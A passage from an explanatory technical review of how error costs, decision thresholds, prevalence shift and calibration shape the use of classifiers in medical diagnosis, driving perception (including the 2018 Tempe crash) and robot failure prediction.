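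NICE still uses the 3% risk threshold. In April 2026 it added a minimum age of 60 to its advice on unexplained weight loss, because a study had found a cancer risk of 3% or more from that age.

Many patients would choose a lower threshold. *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* (Hollinghurst, Banks and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 3,469 people aged 40 and over in the waiting rooms of British family doctors. Each participant read about symptoms with a stated cancer risk of 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% and said whether they would have a test. At a risk of 1%, 87% chose the test, which implies that they considered a missed cancer at least 99 times as bad as an unnecessary test. The share rose only to 89% at a risk of 10%.

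This flat response suggests that many participants ignored the percentages. The share choosing to be tested rose clearly with risk only for colonoscopy, the most unpleasant of the three tests, from 81% at the lowest risk to 89% at the highest. Hollinghurst and colleagues also asked how much people would pay, hoping to find a threshold, but the average offer for a colonoscopy was £380 at a risk of 1% and £367 at 10%. The survey shows that patients want tests at risks well below 3%, but it does not establish their threshold.

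### Why one model needs several thresholds

The right threshold depends on what follows a positive prediction. Wynants and colleagues note that surgery calls for a higher threshold than a scan. They add that a false alarm does more harm in a health system with long waiting lists, because it delays care for someone who needs it.

Vickers and colleagues explain that a more effective treatment lowers the threshold. Suppose a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and gives 1% of its users a serious side effect that is as bad as a heart attack. The drug does more good than harm if 10% of a patient's risk is more than 1%, so the threshold is a risk of 10%. If the drug prevented half of all heart attacks, the threshold would be 2%.

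One risk estimate can also guide several decisions. Under the 2026 American cholesterol guideline, summarised in ACC's *Lower Sooner* (2026), patients with a ten-year cardiovascular risk between 3% and 10% should bring their LDL cholesterol below 100 mg/dL. At 10% or more, the goal is 70 mg/dL. A model trained for a single cost ratio could not support both decisions.

The same guideline shows that an implied cost ratio can be misleading if the predictions are not calibrated. It sets the threshold for considering drug treatment at 3% on a new risk model, PREVENT. The former threshold was 7.5% on an older model that gave higher estimates, and epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) describes the two as roughly equivalent. These thresholds imply cost ratios of 32 to 1 and 12 to 1. Much of the difference comes from the change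 of model, so the ratios alone do not show that cardiologists now regard a missed case as nearly three times as serious.

### When prevalence changes after training

A model learns how common a disease was in its training data, so its predictions are usually wrong in a place where the disease is rarer or more common. If only the prevalence differs, a simple correction solves the problem. Let π₀ be the prevalence in training and π₁ the prevalence where the hospital uses the model. Then

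new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Suppose an engineer trains a pneumonia detector at a hospital where 10% of patients are ill, and a clinic where 2% are ill starts using it. Correcting for the lower prevalence multiplies all odds by (2/98) / (10/90) = 0.184. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.046, a risk of 4.4%. At a cost ratio of 19 to 1 the treatment threshold is 5%, so the clinic should not treat this patient, although the hospital should treat one with the same prediction.

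The clinic can get the same decisions by leaving the predictions alone and moving the threshold. The table gives the threshold for the uncorrected predictions:

| Prevalence where the model is used | Cost ratio 19 to 1 | Cost ratio 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22.3% | 37.7% |
| 10%, as in training | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 1.3% | 2.8% |

A network trained with a weight of 19 can also be adjusted this way. Its threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.84 in the clinic with 2% prevalence, if the weight had its full theoretical effect in training. Otherwise, the engineer has to recalibrate the network on new patients first.

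The clinic can adjust a network trained on expected cost much less, because nearly all its outputs are close to 0 or 1. Used unchanged, the network would lead the clinic to treat everyone with a true risk above about 1%, as if a missed case were 103 times as bad as a false alarm. Correcting for prevalence afterwards hardly helps, because multiplying the odds leaves a prediction of exactly zero at zero, a limit that *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out for a related method. The engineer would have to retrain the network, for example on the old data with a cost ratio of 19 × 0.184 = 3.5.

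In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested the correction on 30 medical imaging tasks. They trained each network once, then created test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. They recalibrated the outputs without changing the network by fitting a scale and a constant for each class to held-out data, using cross-entropy with each class weighted by the ratio of its new to old prevalence.

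On the 24 two-class tasks, this reduced the expected cost of decisions by 25% on average, compared with choosing the most likely class without recalibration. Thresholds tuned on the original data did not carry over to the new prevalence. All mistakes had the same cost in this experiment. Godau and colleagues changed the prevalence by selecting images, so nothing else differed between the old and new patients. Of 53 earlier papers that used the same data, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

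The clinic also has to know its own prevalence. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses a small sample of patients with known outcomes and adds a constant to all log-odds, chosen so that the average prediction equals the observed frequency. In the pneumonia example, this constant would be log 0.184 = −1.69.

Other methods need no new diagnoses. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) mentions Black Box Shift Estimation, which estimates prevalence from the share of patients a model flags. If the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and it flags 11.4% of the clinic's patients, the estimated prevalence is (0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 2%. But if the specificity is really 89%, the estimate falls to 0.6%. A labelled sample is a valuable check for a rare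 disease because a small error in specificity can change the estimate this much.

The prevalence correction assumes that ill patients look the same in both places, and that healthy patients do too. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes an American hospital where this assumption failed. COVID-19 gave many patients without bacterial sepsis a fever, so a sepsis model raised 43% more alerts a day while sepsis cases declined. The hospital withdrew the model. A prevalence correction would have lowered all the predictions, but fever would still have counted as equally strong evidence of sepsis as before.

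Changes over time can also make a model rank patients less accurately. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) predicted antibiotic resistance from the records of four American medical centres. In 21 comparisons, training on earlier patients and testing on later ones lowered the AUC by about 0.04 on average, compared with a random split. A change in prevalence alone would not affect the AUC, so the relation between records and resistance had probably changed too. Changing the threshold or the cost ratio does not correct for that.

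### Scores over a range of conditions

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proposes the DCA log score, named after decision curve analysis, for cases where a developer doesn't know where hospitals will use a model. The score keeps the cost ratio fixed, corrects the predictions for each prevalence in a range, and averages a version of net benefit over that range. The average weights prevalences evenly on the log-odds scale, so those between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 count about as much as those between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

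The result is a clipped form of cross-entropy. In the pneumonia example, prevalences from 2% to 10% correspond to thresholds from 22.3% down to 5% on the uncorrected predictions. Every clinic in this range treats both a patient with a prediction of 50% and one with 90%, so the difference between them does not affect the score, although it would affect ordinary cross-entropy.

The paper illustrates the approach with predictions of in-hospital death from a public part of eICU, a collection of American intensive-care records. The predictions had a higher AUC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, meaning that they separated African American patients more sharply by risk. However, they were badly calibrated for African American patients, while the loss from miscalibration was close to zero for Caucasian patients. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would have missed this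 difference in calibration.

The paper warns that its sample is too small to generalise from, since about 10% of the patients were African American and about 10% of patients died. The comparison also uses accuracy, which treats both types of error as equally bad, so it does not test the score at a ratio such as 19 to 1. It does illustrate how to separate ranking from calibration.

The score can be extended to an uncertain cost ratio, but the formula then contains dilogarithms, which the paper describes as too opaque for practical use. *The continuous net benefit* instead averages net benefit over a distribution of thresholds. For statins, it assumes an average threshold of 12%, with most patients between roughly 6% and 21% (cost ratios of about 15 to 1 and 4 to 1). This spread represents only differences in how well the drug works, so accounting for differences in how much patients mind taking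 it would require another term.

### Decision calibration

Full calibration lets every user apply their own costs, but it is hard to verify when a model predicts many classes, because there are many combinations of probabilities to check. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues introduced decision calibration, a weaker requirement that checks predictions only where they affect a choice. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a set of loss functions and a set of decision rules. For every loss and every rule, the average loss that the model predicts must equal the average loss that occurs.

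For example, a model gives half of a hospital's patients a 1% risk of illness and the other half 3%, but the true risks are the other way round. At a cost ratio of 19 to 1, the treatment threshold is 5%, so the hospital treats nobody. The predicted cost is correct because the predicted and actual rates of illness are both 2% overall. At 49 to 1, the threshold falls to 2%, and the hospital leaves only the first half untreated. It expects a cost of 0.49 per patient in that group, but the actual cost is 1.47. The model is therefore decision-calibrated if the set of cost ratios contains only 19 to 1, but not if it also includes 49 to 1.

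*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) describes a version of decision calibration that covers every decision problem with up to K actions. Under this guarantee, users cannot do better by acting as if they had someone else's costs. Like full calibration, decision calibration does not show that a model can distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

Tang and colleagues extend the idea to losses that are not linear in the outcome, such as a loss that penalises very short survival especially heavily. If m numbers are needed to describe the outcome for such losses, checking decision calibration takes at least on the order of √m examples when users always choose the action with the lowest predicted loss. The number no longer depends on m if users choose each action with a probability proportional to

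e^(−β × predicted loss)

where a larger β makes them favour the best action more strongly. For this smoother rule, Tang and colleagues also give an algorithm that corrects an existing model without increasing its squared error. But a hospital with a fixed threshold does not choose at random. It also has less need of the extension, since any cost matrix for a yes-or-no diagnosis is already linear in the outcome.

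### When to fix the costs before training

Building fixed error costs into the training loss makes most sense when the task is stable, everyone accepts the same utility function, and the model has to be small. For example, a wearable heart monitor may have little memory, or doctors may insist on a decision tree they can check by hand. Such a model can make only a few distinctions, and including the costs in the loss can train it to make the ones that affect treatment.

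Limited data may be another reason. *Panprediction* (2025) notes that full calibration can require more data than minimising one loss directly. But a hospital with a single cost ratio does not need full calibration. Hu and colleagues also found that, if the model has the right form, estimating the probabilities first can need less data than minimising the loss directly.

The case for training with fixed costs is much weaker where people disagree about the costs. A model trained with the 32 to 1 cost ratio implied by NICE's threshold would not suit a patient who wants a test at a 1% risk. Risk-Calibrated Learning has the same drawback, since its penalties of 20 and 5 are part of the training loss. With calibrated probabilities, a doctor can discuss the risk with each patient and apply a different threshold without changing the model. Wynants and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model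 at several thresholds and treating no threshold as part of the model.

To find out which approach is better for patients, researchers would have to assign some patients to a cost-trained model and others to an ordinary model with an adjusted threshold, then compare their health. A trial of medical AI against usual care would not show this. The comparisons by Autor and colleagues and by Barata and colleagues used recorded diagnoses, not patients' later health.

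Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained an ensemble of decision trees on American survey data in which 11.7% of respondents reported misusing prescription opioids. They set a cost of 3 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. At the default threshold of 0.5, the ensemble was right 86.7% of the time but missed 61.5% of the cases. Tuning the threshold on held-out data improved detection. The study does not compare this ensemble with one trained without costs, and it has no patient outcomes, so it cannot show whether training with costs is better than adjusting the threshold alone.

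Missing 61.5% of cases may not have been a mistake at the stated costs. A cost ratio of 3 to 1 implies a threshold of 25%, more than twice the average risk, so the best decisions would leave many true cases unflagged. Washton and Toma chose the new threshold to maximise the F1 score, which does not account for error costs. If missing that many cases is unacceptable, the 3 to 1 ratio was probably too low.

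## Missed pedestrians and false alarms in driving perception

A medical classifier usually makes one prediction per patient. Many driving systems instead use semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of a camera image. Engineers can weight each pixel's loss by its class, as they do for patients, but class weights alone don't account for whether a mistake would lead to a crash, which depends on the whole object, its distance, the car's speed and how the car's planner reacts.

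### Why pixels are a poor measure of harm

A pedestrian 10 metres away fills about 16 times as many pixels as one 40 metres away. If the nearer one fills 8,000 pixels and the farther one 500, a network that detects both but misses 500 pixels around the nearer person's edges can have the same loss as one that misses the farther person completely.

The harm from missing a pedestrian depends on the car's speed as well as its distance, but the pixel loss can be identical at different speeds. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian 18 metres ahead for half a second, and the car then takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 10 m/s². At 30 mph, the car travels 6.7 metres during the miss and needs another 13 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian. At 15 mph, it has 14.6 metres left after the miss and needs only about 4 to stop.

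*EPSM* (2025), a proposed safety score for driving perception, therefore combines the time left before a possible collision with the severity of that collision. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure misses and false alarms separately. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any moment of the miss. For a false alarm, they calculate the braking that the car would need to avoid an object that isn't there:

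braking = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t_react))

Here Δv is the speed at which the car approaches the phantom object, R is the distance to it and t_react is the reaction time. A car travelling at 8 m/s towards a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead would have to brake at 1.4 m/s². Multiplying the average braking by the duration of the false alarm gives the speed lost. In one recording, the speed lost to a phantom that lasted 19 seconds was 7.2 m/s (26 km/h), although the phantom never required hard braking.

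Counting false alarms can rank detection systems wrongly. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, one system detected 36,239 cars that weren't there and another detected 40,172, but the first caused about 50% more needless braking in total because its false detections lasted longer.

Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for a critical error, and many of the rest were also harmless. About 90% of the missed cars rated critical were outside the test car's path and were rated critical only because the collision check ignores lanes. The study measured errors on cars and trucks, not pedestrians, and it did not measure driving outcomes. It calculates braking from the recorded speed at each moment, as if the car had not already braked, so it assigned one false detection an impossible speed loss of 200 m/s.

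### The crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found several faults in what the system did after detecting her.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. It changed its classification several times, and after each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated any object classified as "other" as stationary and ignored such objects unless they were directly in the car's path. During those 5.6 seconds, the system would have passed a test that measured only whether its sensors had detected something.

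Uber's system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. It then held back the brakes for one second. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's engineers had added this delay to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. False alarms can endanger pedestrians if engineers respond to them by making the car slower to brake. The human operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking away from the road.

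Uber later changed the system to keep an object's tracking history when the object's class changes. Fortune (2019) reports that the company told the NTSB its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. These faults were in tracking, path prediction and the braking rule, so the crash is not evidence for or against weighted training.

### Weights based on pixel frequency

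The usual class weights in street-scene segmentation come from counting pixels. *Generating All the Roads to Rome* (2019), a study of road markings, gives the formula for a common method, median-frequency balancing:

w_c = median(f_1, …, f_C) / f_c

where f_c is the number of pixels of class c divided by the total number of pixels in the images that contain this class. For example, with five classes:

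| Class | Frequency f_c | Weight w_c |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 45% | 0.44 |
| Building | 30% | 0.67 |
| Tree | 20% | 1 |
| Car | 4% | 5 |
| Pedestrian | 1% | 20 |

The median frequency is 20%, so pedestrians get a weight of 20 / 1 = 20, which is 45 times the weight of road. If a pixel can only be road or pedestrian, a model that minimizes the weighted cross-entropy labels it pedestrian once the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1/46, or 2.2%.

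Nobody chose this ratio by comparing the harm of a missed pedestrian with the harm of needless braking. If the pedestrians in the images were half as far away, each would fill four times as many pixels and the weight would drop from 20 to about 5, even though people closer to the car are in more danger. A pole that filled 1% of the image area would get the same weight as a pedestrian. The formula also does not account for how many images contain the class, so pedestrians get the same weight whether they appear in 7% of the images or 70%.

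Results with these weights are mixed. *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) summarises an earlier test on SegNet, a segmentation network. Median-frequency weights sharply raised the average accuracy across classes and slightly raised the average overlap score, but lowered the share of all pixels labelled correctly. *Beyond Single Stage Encoder-Decoder Networks* (2020) found similar results with and without the weights.

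The weighting formula can also matter. *FARCLUSS* (2025) compared several weightings on two benchmarks, using labels for only an eighth of the training images. Median-based weights gave average overlap scores of 78.2% and 78.5%. Inverse-frequency weights, which can become extremely large for rare classes, gave 76.1% and 75.4%. All these tests measured pixels, as did the CamVid experiment described earlier.

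### Changing the decision rule after training

Chan and colleagues left the training loss alone and changed how the finished network chooses a class. Instead of the class with the highest probability p_k, their rule picks the one with the highest

p_k / π_k

where π_k is the frequency of class k at that position in the training images. This is the same correction as logit adjustment after training with τ = 1. It minimises expected cost if missing class k costs 1 / π_k.

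The network trained on 19,800 street images from Volkswagen, which contain about 115 times as many pixels of drivable surface as of people. If the rule used these overall frequencies, it would label a pixel that could only be drivable surface or a person as "person" once the probability of a person reached 0.9%. The rule instead uses the frequency at each position, so the implied cost of missing a person is highest where people were rarest in the training images, such as near the top of the picture.

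Chan and colleagues counted segments, connected groups of pixels with the same label that roughly correspond to objects. On 200 test images, the share of person segments the network missed entirely fell from 36% to 17%. The number of predicted person segments rose from 289 to 857, although the images contained only 368 real ones.

A second study, *MetaFusion* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019), added a filter to remove some of the false detections. For each person segment found only by the adjusted rule, boosted decision trees use the network's uncertainty, the segment's position and the surrounding classes to predict whether the segment overlaps a real person. An adjacent bicycle was the most informative feature.

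They tested the method on 500 images from Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes. The first two columns of figures in the table give the numbers of missed people and false detections for the smaller of two networks. The other columns give the total cost of these errors if a missed person is 5, 19 or 99 times as bad as a false detection. The partial adjustment replaces π_k with 0.01 + 0.99π_k, which limits the effect of very low frequencies.

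| Decision rule | Missed people | False detections | Cost at 5:1 | Cost at 19:1 | Cost at 99:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely class | 839 | 865 | 5,060 | 16,806 | 83,926 |
| Partial adjustment | 496 | 2,827 | 5,307 | 12,251 | 51,931 |
| Full adjustment | 476 | 4,885 | 7,265 | 13,929 | 52,009 |
| Full adjustment and filter | 553 | 1,606 | 4,371 | 12,113 | 56,353 |

The full adjustment added about 11 false detections for each person it recovered, but the rate was much higher for the last few people. Going from a slightly weaker adjustment to the full one recovered 9 more people and added 1,730 false detections, or 192 for each person. The filter is clearly worthwhile at a cost ratio of 5 to 1 and makes almost no difference at 19 to 1. At 99 to 1 it raises the cost, because it also removes some real people. The larger network showed the same trade-off, with 8.6 false detections per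 recovered person before the filter and 2.9 after it.

These counts are of objects in single images, and a person counts as found if at least one of their pixels is labelled correctly. A planner might ignore a false detection that lasts one frame, or it might brake.

Frequencies are only one possible source of costs. In a third study, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, applied full cost matrices to Cityscapes, using the rule of least expected cost at every pixel. One matrix, which they call altruistic, makes overlooking a person up to 1,000 times as costly as the least serious mistakes. Another, called egoistic, puts the passenger first. In the part of the image where the road usually lies, the results for person pixels were:

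| Cost matrix | Person pixels found | Predicted person pixels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 94.98% | 89.87% |
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% |

For every 10,000 person pixels, the network correctly identified 483 more with the altruistic cost matrix than with equal costs, but it also wrongly labeled about 13,200 more pixels as people. Most of the pixels it missed under equal costs belonged to people partly hidden behind cars or corners, and it had usually found the rest of the person. The gain in pixels is therefore a poor measure of how many more people a car would avoid.

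Chan and colleagues chose the costs for illustration and do not recommend a particular cost matrix. They argue that engineers cannot avoid the ethical choice by keeping the default rule, because that rule treats confusing a person with the road as no worse than confusing a building with a tree. The three studies show what a cost-based rule can do, but none included a network trained with class weights, so they do not show whether weighted training would do better.

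### Weighting pedestrians by danger

An object detector draws a box around each object instead of labelling every pixel, so engineers can give each pedestrian a separate weight. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, base the weight on time to collision and distance. They calculate all the positions that the car and the pedestrian could reach, and take the earliest time at which the two areas overlap. Each pedestrian then gets a danger score

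κ = (2κ_c + κ_d) / 3

where κ_c falls from 1 to 0 as the time to collision increases and κ_d does the same with distance. The training loss is focal loss with a smaller exponent for pedestrians in danger:

loss = −α × (1 − p)^(2 − κ) × log p

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and α is a constant. For a pedestrian in no danger, κ is 0 and the formula reduces to ordinary focal loss.

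The danger score κ does not work like an error cost. Changing κ from 0 to 1 multiplies the loss by 1 / (1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the pedestrian. This factor is 10 when p is 0.9, but only 1.1 when p is 0.1. Endangered pedestrians therefore continue to influence training after the network has learned to detect them, but the penalty for missing one completely hardly rises.

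Lyssenko and colleagues tested two detectors on nuScenes. They defined the critical zone as less than 1.7 seconds and less than 20 metres from the car, which left only 159 pedestrians:

| Detector | Loss | Critical pedestrians found | Precision, all pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Focal loss | 88.1% | 78.2% |
| RetinaNet | Danger-weighted | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| FCOS | Focal loss | 91.8% | 31.6% |
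| FCOS | Danger-weighted | 95.0% | 32.2% |

The improvements amount to four more pedestrians detected by RetinaNet and five by FCOS. Lyssenko and colleagues report no error bars, and they did not try lowering the detection threshold of the ordinary networks for pedestrians close to the car. With distance alone, the networks found the same share of critical pedestrians as with the combined score, but precision was lower, at 72.1% and 29.1%.

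The evaluation measured object detection rather than driving outcomes. It also could not count the false alarms in the critical zone, because a phantom pedestrian has no true position or speed from which to calculate its danger. If the extra false alarms were concentrated directly in front of the car, overall precision would barely reflect it.

More recent work applies the same idea to other parts of the driving system. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a network that generates video of how a traffic scene might continue. Its loss gives extra weight to the regions around other road users, because an equally weighted loss mostly reflects the background. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) uses a loss that emphasises large errors in predicting where pedestrians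 will walk.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, come closer to measuring the effect on driving. Their loss addresses objects that the network finds but places too far away. It scores the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, and gives each point of the true box the weight

(distance from the car to the box's centre / distance from the car to the point)^a

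With a = 4 and a truck centred 10 metres away, a point on the truck at 8 metres has a weight of 2.4 and one at 12 metres has a weight of 0.48. Leaving the near end of the truck uncovered therefore increases the loss more than leaving the far end uncovered.

Liao and colleagues added this loss to SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans the car's path. Over ten training runs, the average collision rate of the planned paths on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. The standard detection score dropped slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%. The planned paths were on average 0.60 metres from the human drivers' paths, compared with 0.59 before, so the network probably did not avoid collisions just by braking all the time.

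This is a driving outcome only in a limited sense, because nuScenes consists of recordings, so other road users cannot react to the planned path. The same group had earlier compared detection scores with collision rates in closed-loop simulations, where the car acted on its detections. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.70 for the standard precision score and 0.93 for a score that also checks whether the predicted box covers the side of the object facing the car.

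### Weighting warnings by severity in robot navigation

Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, tested weights based on the severity of an event instead of its frequency. The study concerns small wheeled robots, mostly in simulation, and not road vehicles. A classifier examines the robot's recent movements and sensor readings and predicts whether a failure will occur in the next five seconds. Each training example has the weight

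w = 1 + λc

where c is 1 for leaving the planned path, 5 for a near miss, 25 for a collision and 0 if nothing goes wrong. With λ = 2, the weights are 3, 11, 51 and 1.

None of the 2,000 runs in the main simulation produced a collision, so near misses were the most serious events. As λ rose from 0 to 4, logistic regression went from predicting 82.3% of near misses to predicting 99.5%, but its F1 score fell from 0.851 to 0.780. At λ = 2, the false-alarm rate was 33%, compared with 14% for ordinary class balancing.

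A much larger share of the warnings would be false in normal operation than in the test, where the reported precision was 69%. Ferzana had removed most of the uneventful examples, so failures made up 43% of the test data instead of about 8%. At the original frequency, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 20%.

Weighting caught 98.5% of near misses with a false-alarm rate of 33%, while lowering the decision threshold caught 91.8% with a rate of 24%. Because the false-alarm rates differ, the experiment does not show that weighting is better. Ferzana did match the false-alarm rates of two kinds of weighting. At 33%, fixed weighting caught 98.4% of near misses, and weighting that also rises with speed, closeness to obstacles and sensor uncertainty caught 98.6%. Almost all of the second method's apparent advantage had come from raising more alarms.

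The neural network software could not apply weights to individual examples, so Ferzana repeated the costly ones instead, and acknowledges that this oversampling may explain part of the improvement. The network already predicted 99.1% of near misses before oversampling, which left little room for improvement, and it predicted 99.7% afterward.

A separate simulation of 600 runs included 108 collisions. With fixed weights, the model predicted 96.6% of collision examples, up from 85.0%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 24% to 41%. With variable weights, it predicted 98.4% but gave false alarms in 80% of the uneventful examples. These percentages measure predictions for short stretches of time. The warnings did not control the robots, so the study does not show whether the warnings would have prevented collisions or how often they would have stopped the robots unnecessarily.
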